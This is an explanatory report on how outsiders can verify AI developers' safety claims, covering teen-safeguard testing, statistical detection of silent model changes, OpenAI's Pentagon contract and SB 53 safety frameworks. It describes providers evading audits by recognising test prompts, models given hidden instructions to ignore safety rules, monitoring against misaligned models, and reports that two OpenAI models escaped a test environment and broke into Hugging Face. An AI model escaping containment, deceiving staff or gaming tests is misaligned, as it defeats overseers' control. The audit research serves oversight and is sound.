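A failed safeguard and an inactive one can look identical from outside, so a tester needs evidence from the account itself, recorded at the time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users can check whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18 by looking under Age in their Account settings. A dated screen recording of that page before and after each session would show that ChatGPT treated the account as under 18. The homework reminders and the pop-ups that introduce the teen version are also visible signs that it is active. The Institute says it confirmed that its accounts had the new version before it repeated the prompts.

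The age category still doesn't show that every hidden component was running. Testers can check this with a positive control, a case they already know should trigger the safeguard. If an account has produced one alert, its link, the detection system and the parent's contact details can work together. A setup fault is then a less likely explanation for missing alerts later on the same account, although OpenAI might deliberately limit repeat alerts. The Institute's account from after the launch produced only one alert on each of two topics, even though the crisis conversations continued.

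Testers can also check notification delivery separately. OpenAI notifies a parent when a teenager unlinks the accounts, so a tester could unlink them at the end and see whether the message arrives. If it did, a wrong phone number or a blocked email would be unlikely to explain why no message arrived earlier. It still wouldn't prove that the software had been monitoring the conversation.

The testers could have avoided much of this dispute by asking OpenAI before the experiment how long each feature takes to start. They could have asked without revealing which accounts they would use, and published the answer beside the results. If OpenAI had said three hours, it could not have raised the delay as a new objection afterwards. If it had refused to answer, readers could have taken that into account.

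Developers often object to the timing of outside tests. When Common Sense Media criticised several chatbots' mental-health support in November 2025, Meta told Education Week (2025) that the test had taken place before "important updates". A tester who records the version, settings and activation time of every account can judge whether such an objection is valid.

### Funding, later changes and the missing retest

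ABC News reported that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. OpenAI also consulted it on the design of the 2025 parental controls, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that industry provides part of the Institute's funding and states that the Institute has complete editorial independence over its published results. A financial tie to OpenAI would be more likely to make the Institute lenient than to produce its "unacceptable risk" rating, so the tie is a better reason to double-check the favourable findings than to dismiss the critical ones. The group also campaigns for stronger protection of children, which could make its judgement harsher. If the Institute published every prompt, answer and score,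 others could check for bias in either direction.

OpenAI quickly added the activation delay to its instructions, which now state plainly that Study Hours do not block access to ChatGPT. A November 30 copy of OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also describes new messages sent to parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence. OpenAI was still rolling these out gradually, so a tester would again have to find out which accounts had them.

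The archived pages also show a change in the opposite direction. The listed default for letting OpenAI use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models was "Off" on August 1 and "Enabled" by October 28. OpenAI may have changed the setting or only corrected its description, and the pages alone can't show which.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a retest of the alerts, the age estimation or the crisis answers. The Institute already has the 201 crisis prompts and two sets of scores, so a third round would show whether ChatGPT has resumed naming hotlines in answers about depression. To retest the alerts, the Institute would first need to link new accounts and wait at least a day.

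## Unannounced changes to the models behind chatbots

The Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT's crisis answers from July and September 2026 but could not rule out that OpenAI had changed the underlying model in between. Release notes often don't settle such questions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that eight of nine AI developers published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. Since 2023, computer scientists have developed tests that can detect a change from outside, even if the developer doesn't mention it.

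### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. One task was to say whether a number was prime, reasoning step by step. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the result from the paper's first version: GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March, but only 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied this, but the paper seemed to prove the users right.

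The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, which showed that neither was really testing for primes. In one March answer, GPT-4 listed all the divisors it needed to try, then gave its answer without trying any.

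Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between a model's capability, or what it can do, and its behaviour, or what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for the same model. Developers regularly repeat fine-tuning, a cheaper stage of training that can bring out or suppress a capability. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the test could not show that it had lost an ability, because the March version had not demonstrated one. The distinction also applies to safeguards. A chatbot that stops giving minors weight-loss plans can probably still write them, and may do so if a request is worded differently.

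Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. But they picked the composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4's March score is therefore not evidence that it did more than check the last digit. It may have done more, since Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound.

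The change in answer length is easier to interpret. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and four in June, when it did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. A change like that can break software that a business has built on the model, even if the model is as capable as before.

OpenAI openly offered both versions through its API under separate dates, so the study measured how two known versions differed. Detecting an undisclosed change requires a way to tell whether two sets of answers supplied under the same model name came from the same model.

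### Comparing two piles of answers

Chatbots usually vary their answers even when nothing has changed, so a tester needs to know how much variation to expect. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a formal method:

1. Choose some prompts and collect several answers to each from two sources, using the same settings. One source is the service under test. The other is a reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date.
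2. Measure how similar the answers are within each pile and between the piles. The distance between the piles is the average similarity within the first, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.
3. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new piles, and measure the distance again. Repeat this many times. The new piles differ only by chance.
4. Count how often shuffling produces a distance at least as large as the original one. If it seldom does, conclude that the sources differ.

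Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to complete "The weather today is" with one word, ten times in March and ten times in June. In March it answers "sunny" eight times and "rainy" twice, and in June the counts are reversed. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Within the March pile, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, an average of 0.644. The June pile has the same average. Of the 100 pairs that combine a March answer with a June answer, 32 match, an average of 0.32. The distance is

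0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.65

The tester now shuffles the 20 answers, ten of which are "sunny":

| How the "sunny" answers split between the new piles | Distance | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | −0.11 | 34.4% |
| 6 and 4 | −0.03 | 47.7% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.23 | 15.6% |
| 8 and 2, or more unevenly | 0.65 or more | 2.3% |

Chance alone would produce a distance of 0.65 or more only 2.3% of the time. A tester who uses the common 5% threshold would conclude that the chatbot had changed. Gao and colleagues used a stricter 1% threshold for commercial services, and by that standard the tester would need more answers before drawing that conclusion.

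Their own experiments used 20 to 25 prompts, typically the start of a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue, and about ten answers to each. Whole passages almost never match exactly, so they compared answers position by position and counted the matches. They tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by adding a watermark or by quantizing the model (storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run). The test detected a median of 77.4% of such changes, but the rate varied widely. It was 93% for a heavily quantized (4-bit) version of Meta's Llama 3 8B and 79% for a milder (8-bit) version. For the 8-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, it was 6%, no better than the test's rate of false alarms.

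In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which other people's programs use a company's models. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and each endpoint was supposed to serve one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of the published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints run by one company, Together AI, passed. Liang, a coauthor of the paper, had co-founded that company, as the paper discloses. The code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

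A significant difference can have causes other than a company swapping the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran Gao's test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and the test reported a difference every time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test reported a difference 21% of the time.

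### Cheaper monitoring

A single test costs less than a dollar, but catching a change soon after it happens requires constant testing. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, running Gao's test every hour would cost $146 a year for each model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces this to 14 cents a year.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities along with the text, so testers don't have to estimate them from many responses. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process several users' requests together. The researchers therefore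 averaged the probabilities over repeated requests and used shuffling, as Gao did, to decide whether two sets of averages differed.

They compared methods on altered copies of open models, including some they had fine-tuned on only one example. The scores below give the chance that a test rates a changed model more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Needs token probabilities? | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
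|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test of Gao and colleagues | No | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | No | 0.88 | $332 |
| Probabilities after the letter "x" | Yes | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Prompts with tied answers | No | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which used more models and some smaller changes, so its score is only roughly comparable. The method was developed because most APIs don't return probabilities. In the 2025 study, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

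The newer method uses prompts after which the two most probable next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature setting of zero, a model should always pick the most probable token, so it normally gives the same answer every time. When two tokens are tied, small fluctuations in the calculation make the model alternate between two answers. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie and stops the alternation. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

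Both methods found changes in commercial services. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints for various periods over more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The later study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one on January 29. The other seven are unconfirmed, though the researchers thought another changelog entry might be related to two of them.

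The 2025 study found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined total of almost seven years of monitoring. This is decent evidence that OpenAI kept those API models stable, though it doesn't cover the ChatGPT app.

### Providers that try to evade the test

A company could hide a change by behaving properly only during tests, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also mix the answers of two models, so that most of the answers a tester receives are genuine. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues gave other companies' models a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

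Zhu and colleagues designed their test to be hard to recognise. The tester sends the service 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations, each only once, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with a genuine copy of the model. The tester then scores every answer by how likely that copy would be to produce it, and notes where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the service runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If they cluster in one part, the model is probably different.

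Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over every proportion of substituted answers, from none to all, to measure how well it works when only some answers are substituted. The average was 86–90% for models with a hidden instruction to ignore their safety rules, 39–64% for 4-bit versions, and only 5–13% for 8-bit versions, so the test is of little use for detecting 8-bit versions. They did not try the test against a company that knew exactly how it worked.

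Honest companies also complicate the task, because they run the same model with different settings and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated Gao's and Zhu's tests to tolerate such differences. Neither test could then detect a company that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model.

API-TAIL relies on the fact that an unusual setting affects all the answers, while a substitute model affects only some. It scores each answer by how improbable it would be under the claimed model, corrects for any shift in the whole batch, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. But in one test condition it never detected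 the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model. An ordinary update also replaces one release with another, so this is a serious weakness for anyone monitoring updates.

### Three faults in Claude

Users sometimes notice a change without any statistics. In early August 2025, some began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation in late August when they persisted. On September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated status updates, announced that the company had identified the causes. The full explanation followed on September 17. It described three separate faults:

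| Began | Fault | Effect | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | September 4–16, later on Amazon's service |
| August 25 | A configuration error disrupted the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | September 2 |
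| August 25–26 | New code triggered a hidden bug that could discard the most probable token | Worse answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | September 4–12 |

Anthropic thus confirmed that the users were right about the decline, but it denied ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders could not check this denial, because testing the answers can't show whether a bug or deliberate cost-cutting made them worse.

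Anthropic had full access to its own systems and still took weeks to find the faults. Its regular tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read the conversations users complained about. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

An outside test might not have done better in early August. Of 250 requests to Sonnet 4, the number in Gao's standard test, only about two would have gone to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, about 40 would have. These are averages that treat the fault as random, but Anthropic explained that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. One tester might therefore have received mostly bad answers while another received none, which would also explain why some users complained and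 others noticed nothing. A tester would have needed to spread the requests over many accounts.

xAI has also acknowledged unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor connected to xAI's API would probably have missed all three if the altered instructions applied only to the version on X.

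### An earlier sample as the only reference

The Zhu and API-TAIL tests require a genuine copy of the model, so they work only when the developer has published the weights. For GPT or Claude, a tester can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

A company that resells access to a closed model is easier to check, because the developer's official API can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's method this way and found unofficial sellers whose "GPT-5" gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a seller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts tried. No comparable reference exists for OpenAI's own service.

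Developers could do more to help outsiders identify which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in its safety report. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months, though it listed the releases publicly. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. Testers still have to trust Replicate to report the code honestly, but the system shows that precise labelling is practical.

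Even a reliable alarm shows only that something changed. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored in 2025, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converted the output to text. Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests could set off the same alarm. But a new classifier that blocks dangerous requests might not set it off, because the classifier would leave the answer to "x" unchanged.

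To find out whether a model has become safer, testers have to ask it safety questions before and after the change, and the results vary partly by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that two runs on an unchanged model may disagree because the model varies its answers and the AI system that grades them makes mistakes. It recommends measuring this noise first. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, could have run its 201 crisis prompts twice in July. If the share of answers naming a hotline had differed by ten points between those runs, the ten-point fall by September would have been little evidence that the model had changed.

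## OpenAI's limits on military use

Statistical tests for unannounced changes require querying the model, and outsiders can't query the OpenAI models that the US military runs on classified networks. Anyone checking the company's limits on military use therefore has to rely on documents. OpenAI's public usage policy is the easiest of these to check. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that the company removed its explicit ban on military uses on January 10, 2024.

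Two dated copies of the page are enough to confirm this change. Web archives save copies of public pages, and comparison software marks the lines deleted or added between two copies. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions. An archive can usually show only that a page changed between two captures, but OpenAI's changelog, which appears in a comparison by the website ConductAtlas, gives the exact date of this change. OpenAI rewrote much of the page at once, so the software would have marked many lines, and a reader could easily have missed one deleted phrase. Searching both copies for the word "military" is quicker.

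| Date of the text | Relevant wording |
|---|---|
| Before January 10, 2024 | Forbids "weapons development" and "military and warfare" |
| From January 10, 2024 | Forbids using the service to harm yourself or others, for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| October 3, 2025 | Forbids, among other things, "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" |

OpenAI told The Intercept that the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. It later told Army Technology that it was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old ban on "military" uses had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. This is a plausible reason for narrowing the ban, and it confirms that OpenAI had changed the rule as well as the style. The last row comes from a saved copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*. By then the company could approve national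 security uses case by case, and readers of the policy could not tell which ones it had approved.

### Customers who buy through Microsoft

Comparing policy texts can't show how anyone used the models. OpenAI's ban on military use was still in force in June 2023, when Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and resells its software, began selling GPT-4 to defence customers. That October, a Microsoft employee gave the Pentagon a presentation on possible uses of OpenAI's tools. One idea was to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to train battle management systems, which help commanders coordinate strikes. Microsoft said it had not gone ahead with this, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). It added that its own usage policies, not OpenAI's, would apply to anything the Pentagon bought through Microsoft. OpenAI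 could therefore have enforced its ban strictly on its own customers while the military used its models through Microsoft.

Resale also makes denials hard to interpret. In April 2024, OpenAI said it had not sold any tools to the Department of Defense. Six months later, The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) described a memo from US Africa Command, which oversees American military operations on the continent. The command wanted to buy Microsoft's cloud services without considering other sellers, partly because they included "OpenAI tools". OpenAI replied that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command". That can be true, because the seller was Microsoft. A reporter would learn more by asking whether any military unit can use OpenAI's models, either directly or through another company.

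### The agreement of February 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks for the department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which sets out three "red lines" and quotes some passages of the contract.

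| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract passages forbid |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March 2, also intentional domestic surveillance |
| No directing autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

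The red lines are unconditional, but the contract passages have conditions. The department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren (2026), a US senator, quotes this requirement in a letter to the defense secretary and points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. If the department decided that its policy did not require human control in some case, the published passage would not stop an OpenAI model from directing the weapon, and OpenAI would have to rely on its other safeguards.

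OpenAI amended the surveillance terms within days. The original text mentioned only "private information", which would have left out location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The new passage explicitly covers commercially acquired data, although Axios' sources said the two sides had not yet formally signed it. OpenAI also said the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. The published contract passages do not contain that promise.

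OpenAI says the way it deploys the models lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices, so requests go through safeguards that OpenAI operates, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. Since OpenAI is checking its own product, "independently" can only mean independently of the Pentagon.

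These measures could well catch some violations. A classifier might block an analyst's request for a profile of a named American, for example. But a request to find patterns in a table of phone locations might not reveal whose phones they were or what the analyst would do with the answer. Keeping the models in the cloud also does little to prevent surveillance, which needs so much data that it would run there anyway. An unnamed source made this point to The Verge, according to *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). The source also said that much of the work that leads up to an autonomous weapon's strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, happens in the cloud.

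The safeguards also may not cover every way the military can get OpenAI's models. Microsoft has announced that its own OpenAI service is authorised for US government data at every classification level. In 2024, Microsoft said that its own policies governed sales of that service. If they still do, a military unit could use OpenAI's models outside the February agreement.

### What the public has to take on trust

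Critics of the agreement conclude that outsiders have no good way to tell whether OpenAI is staying within the red lines. This is a weaker claim than that OpenAI has crossed them, and their argument has four premises.

Only excerpts of OpenAI's contract are public. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract. OpenAI says it has published the relevant language. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, first promised a fuller explanation, then told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." The critics are right, because a definition or exception elsewhere in the contract could change what the published passages mean. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of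 the Army, doubts that the contract excludes the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but if the contract does exclude the NSA, OpenAI could prove him wrong by publishing that clause.

*The limits depend on laws and policies that can change.* OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published passages support this only in part. They cite the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023, which identifies a single version. But they cite the surveillance laws by their original years, such as 1947 and 1978, and lawyers normally cite a law this way even when they mean the law as later amended. The condition about what department policy "requires" has no date. Another clause may tie all of these to a particular date, but OpenAI has not published one.

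Current law already permits much of what many people would call surveillance. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and its lawyers approved. The March 2 amendment seems to rule out deliberate tracking with such data, which is a real improvement. It does less to limit incidental collection, in which an agency gathers Americans' data while targeting foreigners, because it forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking.

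*The military's use is classified.* OpenAI says its cleared staff are involved. This partly addresses the concern that nobody outside the military is watching, but those staff can't tell the public what they see, and they may not see everything. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may know little about how the military uses its models. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether its tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI says its agreement has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's did, so its executives might be able to answer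 such a question.

*OpenAI vouches for itself.* Mulligan replied that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. A filter can block a forbidden request whether or not anyone trusts OpenAI, but the public has no figures on how often it does. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would have to notice the violation and then give up the income. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security work that it "is not a government oversight body".

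### A disputed clause

In September 2026 The Intercept obtained more of the contract record, receiving over 400 pages about the four companies' deals after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that one version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same number.

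OpenAI said the clause came from an early draft by the department, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the final contract did not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no page was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

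The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, and OpenAI's own account confirms this. It doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. The request is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement in March that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", unless she meant only the later negotiations. Even a signed clause would not prove that anyone had crossed a red line, since a model may seldom refuse because its users rarely ask for anything forbidden.

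The documents partly support OpenAI on another point. The version dated February 27 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, as OpenAI had said. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain how OpenAI verifies compliance, but the government blacked out the whole section. The Intercept sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024, but readers can check its reading of the disputed clause because it published the document.

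### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked memo | Africa Command's case for buying Microsoft's services | What an agency wanted and why | How it used the tools |
| Contract excerpts | OpenAI's published passages | The exact wording of some terms | The omitted terms, and whether anyone obeys them |
| Unnamed officials | Axios' report that the amendment was unsigned | Events that no public document yet records | The source's knowledge and motives |
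| Procurement records | Payments to OpenAI | That an agency bought something, and for how much | Its use, and purchases through other companies |
| Court filings | Each side's account of Anthropic's contract | What a party is willing to assert in court | Whether the assertion is true |

Documents sometimes confirm what unnamed sources have said. Before the classified deal, Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* cited people briefed on the matter who said the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". The contract passage OpenAI later published allows "all lawful purposes". The dispute with Anthropic also revealed earlier terms. According to Warren, the Pentagon is fighting in court to remove limits it had accepted on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

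Procurement records have gaps, even though they look like the firmest evidence. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract to train the military's cyberwarfare command to use AI. That was 75% more than the $2 million the government had committed under OpenAI's "$200 million" deal, in which $200 million is only a ceiling. Hardly anyone had noticed the contract, partly because agreements of this type don't appear on the government's main public spending website. The contract was active when OpenAI announced that intelligence agencies were excluded, but it doesn't contradict the announcement because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency.

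A listed contract may also be fake. Poulson reports that a security researcher inserted two fake $1 awards to OpenAI into official databases to expose a flaw. Fortune (2024) noted that records may list another company as the main contractor when OpenAI does part of the work.

A records search that finds nothing proves even less. In *Microsoft Azure's OpenAI Service*, Heeter asked the Pentagon for training materials and usage policies on Microsoft's version of OpenAI's tools, and the result was "No Responsive Documents". The office that handled the request might have held no such documents even if other parts of the military used the tools every day.

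### Who could check

Outsiders cannot verify that OpenAI's red lines are being followed by testing the public version of ChatGPT, because the military's version may behave differently and the red lines mostly concern what users do with the answers. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that in August 2026 the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. Military staff can try that product, but it is also separate from the system on classified networks.

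A proper check would need the full contract, a sample of requests and the classifiers' responses to them, and records of what the military did with the answers. The Defense Department's inspector general can legally demand the department's records. The armed services and intelligence committees of Congress can hold closed hearings and issue subpoenas, including to OpenAI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine how the department enforces its contracts.

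Congress did not even have the contracts when Senator Warren wrote her letter on July 6, 2026. She said that the department had provided no details beyond the permission for lawful use, despite earlier requests. She asked for the full terms of its agreements with eight companies and asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. A committee can compel an answer if enough of its members agree, but a single senator cannot.

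These bodies could publish a summary without revealing operations. It might give the number of requests they sampled, how many involved Americans' data, and how often OpenAI's classifiers missed a forbidden use. However, the inspector general is not fully independent of the department. The defense secretary can block an inquiry that would need access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then tell Congress why.

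## Claims about internal safety procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers also make promises about their internal practices, such as guarding against a powerful model misbehaving while their own staff use it. These promises usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks trigger which safeguards. Like the limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, they cover systems that outsiders can't query. Outsiders still checked two such claims in 2026. A watchdog group compared two documents that OpenAI had published, and an evaluator spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The main question in both checks was whether the company had reached a threshold at which its own rules became stricter.

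### What SB 53 makes enforceable

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made previously voluntary safety frameworks legally binding. The law covers AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026). Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The company must then follow its framework and must not make misleading statements about whether it does.

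Companies must also tell the state within 15 days if unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control of one, causes injury or damage. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general enforces the law by seeking civil penalties, which Nolan reports could reach millions of dollars.

SB 53 requires a company to implement the framework it has announced, but the company writes that framework itself, and the law sets no standard for whether the result is effective. A company that promised little and kept its promises would comply. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's demand as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

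OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025. Two of its models later escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A month after that, in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the head of an AI company who thinks such a rule may be necessary but would burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

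### Two documents about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards its framework required for such a model. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance".

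Anyone can repeat most of the group's check, because it relies on two public documents: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated April 15, 2025) and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. The dispute is over safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

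| Question | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model High in cybersecurity? | When it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | OpenAI treats this model as High because it "cannot rule out" that it is |
| What does High require inside OpenAI? | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The same safeguards, but only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
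| What is long-range autonomy? | The ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | OpenAI has no evidence that the model has enough of it, and no robust test for it |
| Were the safeguards in place? | | OpenAI monitors internal use, but not in a way adequate for a formal report on such safeguards |

The last row largely establishes what OpenAI had done. Its monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it did not check the model's actions as they happened, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring does not protect against harm. OpenAI argued that the framework's standard did not apply, not that it had met the standard. In an added note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the intended meaning was to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction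 with" long-range autonomy.

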